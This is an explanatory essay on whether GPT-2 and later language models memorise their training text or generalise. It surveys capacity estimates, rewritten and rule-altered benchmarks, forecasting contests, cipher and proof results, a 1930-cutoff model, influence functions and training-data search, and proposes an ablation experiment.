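If the figure holds for GPT-2's 1,558 million parameters, the model could store about 5.6 billion bits, or 700 MB. WebText is 40 GB, but most of it is predictable, so it can be compressed. GPT-2 needed 0.93 bits to encode each byte of the Wikipedia text in enwik8. At roughly one bit per byte, WebText contains about 40 billion bits, seven times what GPT-2 could hold. GPT-2 therefore cannot have memorised most of its training text.

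Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text and found that performance on unseen text began to improve when the training set exceeded the model's capacity. Once a model has no room left for individual passages, it has to save space by learning patterns that many of them share. WebText probably far exceeded GPT-2's capacity. When the researchers trained models on large, carefully deduplicated datasets, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. This is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' findings, because OpenAI removed duplicate documents but not strings repeated within or across documents.

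Other estimates of capacity are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews several, including one by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that capacity depended on how often a model saw each fact. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats Morris and colleagues' experiment with random labels and a different family of transformers.

| Estimate | Material to store | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of GPT-2 |
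|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 700 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 390 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 195 MB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 | 150 to 160 MB |

The estimates differ by more than a factor of four, partly because the experiments measure different things. All of them are extrapolated to GPT-2 from other models. How much a model stores depends on how often it sees each fact, which may help to explain GPT-2's poor general knowledge. A fact stated once in WebText came up only about 12 times in training, far fewer than the 100 in the table. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters even with 100 passes through the data. That is more than 600 times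 the size of GPT-2.

GPT-2's capacity cannot settle whether it had memorised the answers to a particular test, because answers take up so little space. Each of the 273 Winograd schemas has two possible answers, so a complete answer key needs only 273 bits, which fits in 35 bytes.

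## Tests on new and altered problems

If a model does well on a test because it has memorised the answers, its score should fall on new questions that require the same skill. Researchers can therefore look for memorisation without access to the training text, which most developers keep private.

A little algebra shows how large a fall to expect. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the test's answers and gets a share s of all other questions right through skill. Then

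old score = m + (1 − m)s
new score = s
drop = m(1 − s).

A model with s = 0.5 that has memorised a fifth of the test scores 60% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones. With s = 0.95, the same amount of memorisation raises its score on the old questions by only one point, because the model would have got most of them right anyway. A small drop in a strong model's score is therefore good evidence that it could answer most of the questions without memorising them, but weak evidence that it had never seen the test. The calculation assumes that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, and most disputes about these tests concern that assumption.

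### Newly written school problems

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), the company Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what share price would give him a total profit of $24.

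To match GSM8K's difficulty, the researchers asked for problems with the same numbers of solution steps, had a second person solve each one, and selected problems so that the answers were of similar size. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems.

The last column of the table applies the formula above to the published scores. It is an estimate, not a measurement.

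| Model | Old problems | New problems | Implied share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 12% |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | 29% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | None |
| GPT-2, largest version | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Copying cannot be the main source of these scores. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with one of the larger drops, still solved half of the problems it could not have seen. The strongest models' scores hardly dropped, but the test is too imprecise to rule out memorisation. Given sampling error, GPT-4o's true drop could be about 2 points, which would be consistent with it having memorised 30% of the old test.

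A drop does not prove that a model stored the answers either. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models with larger drops also gave the text of the old test a higher probability, as would be expected if they had trained on it. The rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd dropped by 7 points but gave the old test a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model to grade its reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this had leaked information about the solutions. Developers can also cause a drop by collecting training problems that resemble the test, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

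The drops for individual models also depend on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples, the drop for Meta's Llama 3 8B shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. A pattern across a family of models, such as the one the researchers found for Phi and Mistral, is more convincing than a single figure.

The test shows nothing about GPT-2 because its score on the old problems was already too low to fall much. It solved only about 12 of 1,319 old problems and 8 of 1,205 new ones. The researchers included it as a control because it came out before GSM8K.

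### New names and numbers

Writing new problems takes a lot of work, and nobody can be sure that they match the old ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers while keeping the solution steps the same. They also made harder versions with two additional relevant clauses, and others with one clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

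| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers concluded that the models matched each problem to solution steps they had seen in training rather than reasoning formally.

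The drops in the first two columns only weakly support that conclusion. An accuracy of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, so Gemma's score on the originals could easily be a few points too high by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the original score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that it is a sample, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their drops are not significant if it is treated as one. They also point out that 21 of 25 models did better on the originals than on the average new version. But all 25 answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would have benefited.

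Adding an irrelevant clause lowers accuracy by far more than chance would explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause often didn't help.

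However, this version tests a different skill, because a model has to notice that some information is useless, which school problems rarely require. A model that had memorised nothing could still fail, so the result is evidence of a shallow method of solution rather than of copied answers. The researchers wrote that they would not expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they did not give the problems to any pupils, which would have made the result easier to interpret.

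### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A model can still solve a problem with new numbers by using a procedure it has practised many times, so changing the rules is a harder test. Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). For example, they swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position of chess, retuned a guitar, and invented a version of the programming language Python that counts positions in a list from one instead of zero.

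Their simplest example is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 10 comes after 8. To add 27 and 65, we start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, which gives 103. Somebody who adds in base 10 instead gets 92, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

Two-digit addition suits this treatment because a large model could memorise the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so correct answers in base 10 don't show whether it can add. To check that a model had understood the changed rule, the researchers also asked it which number follows a given one in the new base.

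The tests covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. Most scores under the changed rules were better than guessing but well below those under the usual rules, and in arithmetic some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests that the differences in scores came from familiarity rather than difficulty. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between the usual and changed rules but did not close it.

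People would probably do worse in base 9 too. Most adults have memorised that 7 + 5 is 12, which doesn't help them in base 9, although they still understand carrying. So a model could do worse in base 9 and still have learned the general procedure. Wu and colleagues reply that people can get the right answer given enough time, whereas the models had room to write out their steps and still failed. This is a reasonable hypothesis about people, but they did not test it. They also accept that the new tasks may be inherently harder, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

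The models' successes are easier to interpret than their failures. Memorising base-10 sums does not give a model the correct answers in base 9, so a model that gets them right has learned something more general, unless it has also seen many base-9 sums. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. The researchers concluded that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model.

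GPT-2 is again too weak for the test, since even GPT-3 models several times its size got fewer than a fifth of ordinary two-digit sums right. The most useful altered test of GPT-2 is still the one that swapped the two candidates in Winograd schemas. GPT-2 could do the original task, so it is informative that its accuracy fell after the swap but stayed above chance.

These scores from 2023 and 2024 are also a poor guide to current models, which are much stronger at mathematics. CL-bench, the 2026 test with invented laws and programming languages, is a better guide to how recent models handle unfamiliar rules. Even the best model failed most of the test's tasks, but they were much longer and harder than adding in base 9.

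### Invented words

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues ran a small test with invented words, because a model cannot have copied a sentence containing a word that did not exist when it was trained. They showed GPT-3 a definition of a "whatpu", a small furry animal, and a sentence using the word. GPT-3 then wrote sentences for five other words from their definitions. It wrote about a father driving to work in a "Burringo", defined as a car with very fast acceleration. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it formed the past tense "screeghed" but used the verb a little awkwardly.

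The researchers published GPT-3's first attempt at each word, which makes this a fairer demonstration than GPT-2's hand-picked samples. But it covers only five words and has no numerical score. Most of the sentences also require little more than using the new word like a familiar one. A model that has read thousands of sentences about cars can put "Burringo" where "car" would go. This is a modest kind of generalisation, since no page contained the sentence. The new verb is a slightly better test because the model had to inflect it.

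In more recent experiments, such as the 2026 study of meanings defined in prompts, models must do more with a new meaning than write one plausible sentence, and they often do poorly. The original test is also no longer reliable for new models, because its invented words have been on the web since 2020.

### Forecasts of future events

Researchers can avoid leaked answers by asking about things that have not happened yet. For example, no training text contains the number of cars Tesla will deliver next quarter.

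Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between professional forecasters and bots, programs built around language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference is not significant, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

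The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a separate benchmark and concludes that AI systems likely forecast as well as superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

These results can't come from memorised outcomes, but a good forecast can be made without much original reasoning. A bot can look up how often similar events have happened, or copy other forecasters by repeating the odds on a betting market. A contest also tests the whole system, including any web search and the way its builder combines several forecasts, rather than the language model alone.

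### Unsolved ciphers

Like a forecast, an old undeciphered letter has no published answer, though its answer already exists. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a Napoleonic cipher from 1809 in six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that the model worked from one blurry reproduction in a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists.

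Nobody had fully read the cipher before, so the model could not have copied a full reading. It could have used well-known methods, such as guessing common words and testing whether the resulting key makes sense elsewhere. The security expert Bruce Schneier remarks in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) that AI is good at tasks that require a lot of searching and testing. A long cipher suits this approach because a wrong key soon produces nonsense.

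Short ciphers are riskier because several keys can give readable messages, and a model that writes fluently may find a convincing but wrong one. Schneier discusses a two-line string of numbers from a 1653 book, which Claude Fable 5.1 solved in 44 minutes, though one of his readers linked to a claimed refutation. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, and in theory roughly 28 letters of English are enough to leave one sensible reading. More complicated ciphers need longer texts.

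### New proofs

Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. If a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can verify that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so convincing prose cannot make up for an invalid step. People do not have to trust the argument, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, presents an unreleased model's results on open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems, 63% of them fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42%. Within days, it had withdrawn three of the results and repaired 14.

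Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at its peak. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*). OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day.

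The model could not have copied such a proof unless one already existed. An obscure problem that specialists consider open might have a solution in a forgotten paper, but this is very unlikely for a conjecture that leading mathematicians had worked on for 35 years. The model also could not have succeeded by luck, as it might on a multiple-choice test, because a long proof fails if a single step is wrong.

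A new proof can rely largely on existing methods. An OpenAI model solved one of Paul Erdős's favourite problems in combinatorial geometry. The mathematician Noga Alon, quoted by OpenAI, calls the solution an outstanding achievement and says that it applies "fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory". Nobody had used these tools successfully on this problem before. Human mathematicians often work in the same way, so using existing tools doesn't rule out generalisation. But this proof doesn't show how far a model can go when existing tools are not enough. The local smoothing proof is stronger evidence on that question, since its key step was a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

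Search alone does not explain most of the October results either. A computer can sometimes disprove a general claim by trying cases until one fails, but Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which have to cover every case, often infinitely many.

### Why later successes do not settle the question about GPT-2

These proofs refute the view that a language model can only repeat or lightly edit what it has read. Some critics of GPT-2 held a similar view, which could have been a fair description of GPT-2 even though it was wrong about language models in general.

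Recent models differ from GPT-2 in size, in their further training, and in the long working they write out before they answer. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the October results took between 1 and 20 million tokens. GPT-2 could process only 1,024 tokens at once, and in OpenAI's tests it usually had to answer immediately. An ability that depends on the further training or the long working may have been entirely absent in 2019.

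GPT-2's failures are equally inconclusive. A model may fail school problems because it is bad at arithmetic, which wouldn't show that it copied its answers to other tests. Altering tasks that GPT-2 could do would be more informative, and researchers can still try this because its weights are public. For instance, they could change the names, places and dates in CoQA's news passages. Answers with the new details would show that GPT-2 was using the passage, while answers with the original ones would show that it was recalling the article.

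## Tests that control or trace the training text

A question can be new to the person who wrote it and still closely resemble something in the training text. If a model answers it correctly and only the developer can search that text, nobody else can tell whether the model worked out the answer or adapted one it had seen. Failures, such as wrong sums in base 9, are no easier to interpret.

Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the training text so they know certain material is missing. They can also trace a model's answers through training text they can search.

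The simplest control is to test a model on text written after its training period. *Mind the Gap* (2021) warns that when training and test text come from the same period, parts of a test can end up in the training data unnoticed. But it also reports that models predict text less well the further it lies beyond their training period. A lower score on later text can therefore reflect changes in the world and the language rather than memorisation of the earlier text.

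### A language model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) took the idea much further in *Introducing talkie*. Alec Radford was also the first author of the GPT-2 paper. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The team chose this cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

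Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930, so talkie's training text should contain no computer programs. If talkie can write one, it must be using examples in the prompt and whatever it learned about language, logic and arithmetic from old books.

For comparison, the team trained a "modern twin" of the same design on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages, using the same amount of computation. On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

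The twins differ in the quality of their text as well as its date. Software transcribed the old pages from scans and made many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Part of talkie's disadvantage therefore comes from transcription errors rather than from never having seen the web.

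### Learning to program from the prompt

The team tested programming with HumanEval, a set of Python problems published by OpenAI. They used pairs of models of increasing size, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on web pages. Each prompt contained randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the opening of a function for the model to complete. Each model had 100 tries at each problem and succeeded if at least one program worked.

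This is a lenient standard. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on any one try, its chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^100. A model that is right once in a hundred tries on average has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once, and one that is right once in a thousand has about a 10% chance. The measure is good at detecting a very weak ability, but a model can also succeed by luck.

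Levine and colleagues reported the scores in a chart and a written summary. The vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones but improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct programs were either simple one-line functions, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a cipher function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the vintage model had to write the function that decodes it. Python represents the letters a to z by the numbers 97 to 122. The encoding function has a line that adds 5 to a letter's number, subtracts 97, takes the remainder after division by 26 so that the alphabet wraps round, and adds 97 again. The model copied this line and changed "+ 5" to "− 5".

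| Step | Encoding x | Decoding c |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the letter | 120 | 99 |
| Add or subtract 5 | 125 | 94 |
| Subtract 97 | 28 | −3 |
| Remainder after division by 26 | 2 | 23 |
| Add 97 | 99, which is c | 120, which is x |

The changed line works partly by luck. Python gives 23 as the remainder of −3 divided by 26, but some programming languages give −3, which would make the decoded letter wrong. A model trained on old books could hardly have learned which convention Python follows.

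Levine and colleagues think the solution suggests an understanding of inverse functions. This is possible because a reader of old books could learn that decoding undoes encoding and that subtraction undoes addition. But the model had to change only one character, and it had 100 tries. If it wrote a minus sign there once in 50 tries for any reason, it would have an 87% chance of solving the problem. A simple control would be to ask for a second encoding function and count how often the model makes the same change. If it makes the change much more often when the function's name begins with "decode", the name is affecting its output.

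The writer Robin Sloan is less impressed. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Sloan (2026) writes that a clever person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, but that talkie can't, "not really". He also asked it whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, a connection Claude Shannon made in the late 1930s, and its answer was no. Sloan admits that this was not a fair test, because nobody has trained talkie to reason at length, and he thinks a larger version might do better.

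The team planned to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026. It had apparently not come out by September, when *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, still used the first talkie. So it is still unclear how far the slow improvement with scale continues.

ricdomolm, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has since given talkie far more help with programming than a few examples, fine-tuning it on 100,000 records of software agents at work and describing the result in *talkie-1930-coder*. The same user gave the web-trained twin identical training for *talkie-web-coder*. Both models then tried to fix 446 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Talkie solved an average of 20 (4.48%) over five runs, and the twin averaged 25.7 (5.75%) over three. Two of the twin's runs solved 23 problems each, as did talkie's best two, so the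 difference could easily be chance.

This second experiment suggests that pretraining on old books is nearly as good a starting point for learning to program as pretraining on web pages, at least at this low level of skill. It does not test whether a model can program without having seen programs, because the fine-tuning data contained many of them.

### Later text that slipped in

Levine and colleagues' own results show that later text can get into the training data of vintage models, which they call "contamination-free by construction". A library may have recorded the wrong date for a document, or an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. The team used software to filter the text for anachronistic phrases, but some later material got through. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name laws that Franklin D. Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter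 model can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured such leaks in several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They asked the models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. For 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, the chat version of talkie gave both the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. It never gave both for the 1,025 later events, but it did give such information for about nine of them (0.9%).

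These figures probably understate the leak. If talkie can't recall two thirds of the events it was supposed to learn about, it will also fail to recall much of what it learned from leaked text.

TypewriterLM also had leaks, and Luo and colleagues traced two of them to particular volumes. One was about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other was about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library's date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes printed decades later.

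These leaks are not a serious problem for the programming test. Python dates from the 1990s, and a leaked history of the United Nations would not teach a model to write it. Any leaked code would have helped talkie, so leaks cannot explain its poor result. They would matter much more if a future model made a striking discovery, such as Shannon's, because a single later textbook could contain it.

The chat version has a further problem, because modern language models helped to train it. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old works. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles. In the test by Luo and colleagues, the chat version got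 34.5% of the earlier events fully right, while the base model, without this extra training, got only 2.9%. Most of the improvement may come from learning how to answer questions, but some could come from Claude. The base model is therefore the better choice for experiments on generalisation.

Outsiders could check for leaks more easily if they could search the training text. In a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) quotes Levine saying the team would do its best to share the data, or at least scripts to reproduce it. In May 2026, talkie's Hugging Face page still listed three models and no datasets.

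### GPT-2 against models that never saw the web

Luo and colleagues also compared historical models with the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a description of an everyday situation. Its questions come from modern web text. They made one version without modern topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite part of it in older prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

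| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Original | Without modern topics | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 | 2017 | 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

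Guessing would score 25%, so talkie did far better than chance on situations described by people born long after its training books were printed. A model can evidently reach GPT-2's score on this test without reading the pages the test came from, although talkie needed about eight times as many parameters as GPT-2.

GPT-2's lead over TypewriterLM fell from 12 points to about one on the rewritten questions, which differed from the originals only in style and period. The rewritten questions were probably not harder in general, because the historical models did better on them. Part of GPT-2's score on modern tests therefore seems to come from familiarity with how people write on the web. That familiarity is narrower than the general understanding of everyday situations that the test is supposed to measure, though it is not memorisation of answers.

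### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

A researcher who has the training text can ask which documents made a particular answer more likely. The exact method is to remove one document, retrain the model from scratch and measure how the probability of the answer changes. Retraining for each of millions of documents is not feasible, so researchers estimate each document's effect from the finished model.

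They first calculate which small changes to the model's parameters would make the answer more likely. They then calculate how training on a given document pushes the same parameters. If the two directions agree, the document probably helped. The estimate also has to allow for the rest of the training text, because a parameter that millions of other documents hold in place will hardly move in response to one more. In symbols,

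influence = a · H⁻¹ · d,

where a describes how each parameter affects the log-probability of the answer, d describes the document's push on each parameter, and H, the Hessian, describes how strongly the training text as a whole resists changes.

In a hypothetical model with only two parameters, raising the first increases the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 2, and raising the second increases it at a rate of 1. The training text resists changes to the first parameter with a strength of 6 and to the second with a strength of 1. A document that pushes only the first parameter, with a strength of 3, has an influence of 2 × 3/6 = 1. A document that pushes only the second, with a strength of 1, has the same influence, 1 × 1/1 = 1. Without the correction for resistance, the first document would look six times as important as the second.

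Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million training documents by influence.

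The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found answers only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even though they also counted answers split across documents. For (7 − 4) × 7, for instance, one page stating that 7 − 4 is 3 and another stating that 3 × 7 is 21 would together have counted as an answer. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they did find some of the steps in lower-ranked documents, so those steps were in the training text but had little influence on the models' answers.

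The influential documents for mathematics questions more often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or code for finding a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. For factual questions, the influential documents were mostly different for each question.

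This is good evidence that the models had learned procedures and applied them to new numbers. It does not show that they could invent a procedure, and a page explaining how to find a slope is a naturally occurring demonstration of the task. The evidence is also limited to easy mathematics, because Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problems that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

The models might instead have copied the answers from rare documents outside the sample of 5 million. Ruis and colleagues used a sample because ranking all the training text for one question would take about as much computation as training the model. They consider copying unlikely for sums with small numbers, since the sample contained many of the steps and the models did not rely on them. When they tried questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, the shared pattern of influence mostly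 disappeared. Still, they describe their results as evidence and not proof.

The estimate also takes shortcuts by treating the layers of the network as independent, leaving out the attention parameters and ignoring the models' later fine-tuning. The researchers therefore checked it by removing text and retraining, though only with fine-tuning data. The check showed that the estimates do pick out text that matters. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at reasoning and reading comprehension fell significantly more when they removed the documents ranked as most influential than when they removed the same number at random.

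Ruis and colleagues cite earlier research by Grosse and colleagues, which found that smaller models depend on text more closely related to their output, while larger ones draw on more abstractly related text. GPT-2 had less than a quarter of the parameters of the smaller Cohere model, so it probably relied more on close matches than that model did.

### Searching an open training set

Searching for copied wording takes much less computation than estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the OLMo models, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish all the training text. The tool compares a model's response with 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about four and a half seconds.

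The tool is this fast because its makers sorted the training text in advance. They treated the text from each position onwards as a separate entry and put all the entries in order, as in a dictionary. To check a phrase, the software finds where it would belong in this list. If the phrase is missing, the longest partial match, counting from the phrase's first word, is in the entry just before or just after that place. The software repeats this from each word of the response and keeps the longest and most unusual matches. Liu and colleagues can show how far a match extends and open the document it comes from, whereas OpenAI's 2019 search of WebText could only establish whether a sequence of eight words occurred.

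In one example, an OLMo model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. One step of the solution calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found that step word for word in the training text. The model may have remembered the result, or it may have calculated it and written it in the usual way. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer.

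Finding no match also does not prove generalisation, because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their English factual questions in documents written in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

Computer code has the same problem. A programmer can rename "price" and "quantity" in a copied program to "p" and "q" without changing what it does, but each new name interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace traced renamed code well in 7-token pieces, which seldom contained a changed name, but fell well behind a rival method on pieces longer than 15 tokens. The true source no longer came first because the search broke the longer pieces into short fragments that occurred in many programs.

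A model can also put together an answer from several documents when none of them contains the whole answer. Whether that counts as generalisation depends on how much work the combination required, which a search for matching text can't measure.

### An experiment for a model of GPT-2's size

Removing text and retraining avoids most of these difficulties, because it shows directly what a model can do without the material. A 1930 cutoff is a blunt way to do this, because it removes not only Python but also the web's vocabulary, subjects and cleaner text. It would also make GPT-2's summarisation test meaningless, since nobody wrote "TL;DR:" before the internet. Shao and colleagues' experiment, which removed only mixed-language documents, is a better guide.

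The same approach could settle how much GPT-2's other abilities owed to demonstrations. Researchers would need an open collection of web pages like WebText and a task that a model of this size can do reasonably well, such as answering questions about a passage. They would train models on three versions of the collection:

- the complete text;
- the text without demonstrations of the task, such as interviews about a story, reading exercises and lists of questions with answers;
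- the text without an equal amount of other material of similar length and quality.

The third version is necessary because removing any text might lower the score. In the second and third versions, the researchers would replace the removed text with unrelated pages, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The test would need new questions and passages about invented people and places, so that remembered facts could not help.

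Suppose guessing scores 25, a model trained on the complete text scores 55, a control trained with unrelated material removed scores 54, and a model trained with demonstrations of the task removed scores 35. The control scores 29 points above guessing. Demonstrations account for 19 of those points, and the model can get the other 10 without them. If removing demonstrations lowered the score to 25, the model would have learned the task entirely from examples on web pages. If the score stayed at 54, the ability would have come from something more general.

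The hardest part would be finding the demonstrations. The researchers should compare meaning as well as wording, use influence estimates, and read a random sample of the remaining pages to estimate how many they had missed. They could then remove half of the demonstrations, then 90%, then as many as possible. If the score kept falling towards chance as they removed more, that would suggest that the remaining points above chance also came from demonstrations they had missed, while a score that levelled off would suggest that those points came from something else.

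The experiment should cover all four GPT-2 sizes, since smaller models may depend more on demonstrations, as they did for translation. Each combination of size and version also needs several runs with different random starting values. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs of each version would give a difference between two versions a standard error of about 1.9 points, enough to detect a drop of 4 or 5 points fairly reliably. Four sizes, three versions and five runs make 60 models, not counting any partial removals.

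That would have been a very large project in 2019, but training small models is now cheap. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Cristi Constantin, 2026) describes training a 340-million-parameter model, about the size of the second-smallest GPT-2, on text from before 1900 for a total of roughly $80. At that price, 15 models of this size would cost $1,200. Training on a collection as large as WebText would cost more, and training the largest model would cost more still, but a university laboratory could afford it.

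WebText is not public, so outsiders could only study how a model like GPT-2 learns from a similar collection. OpenAI could run the experiment on WebText itself.
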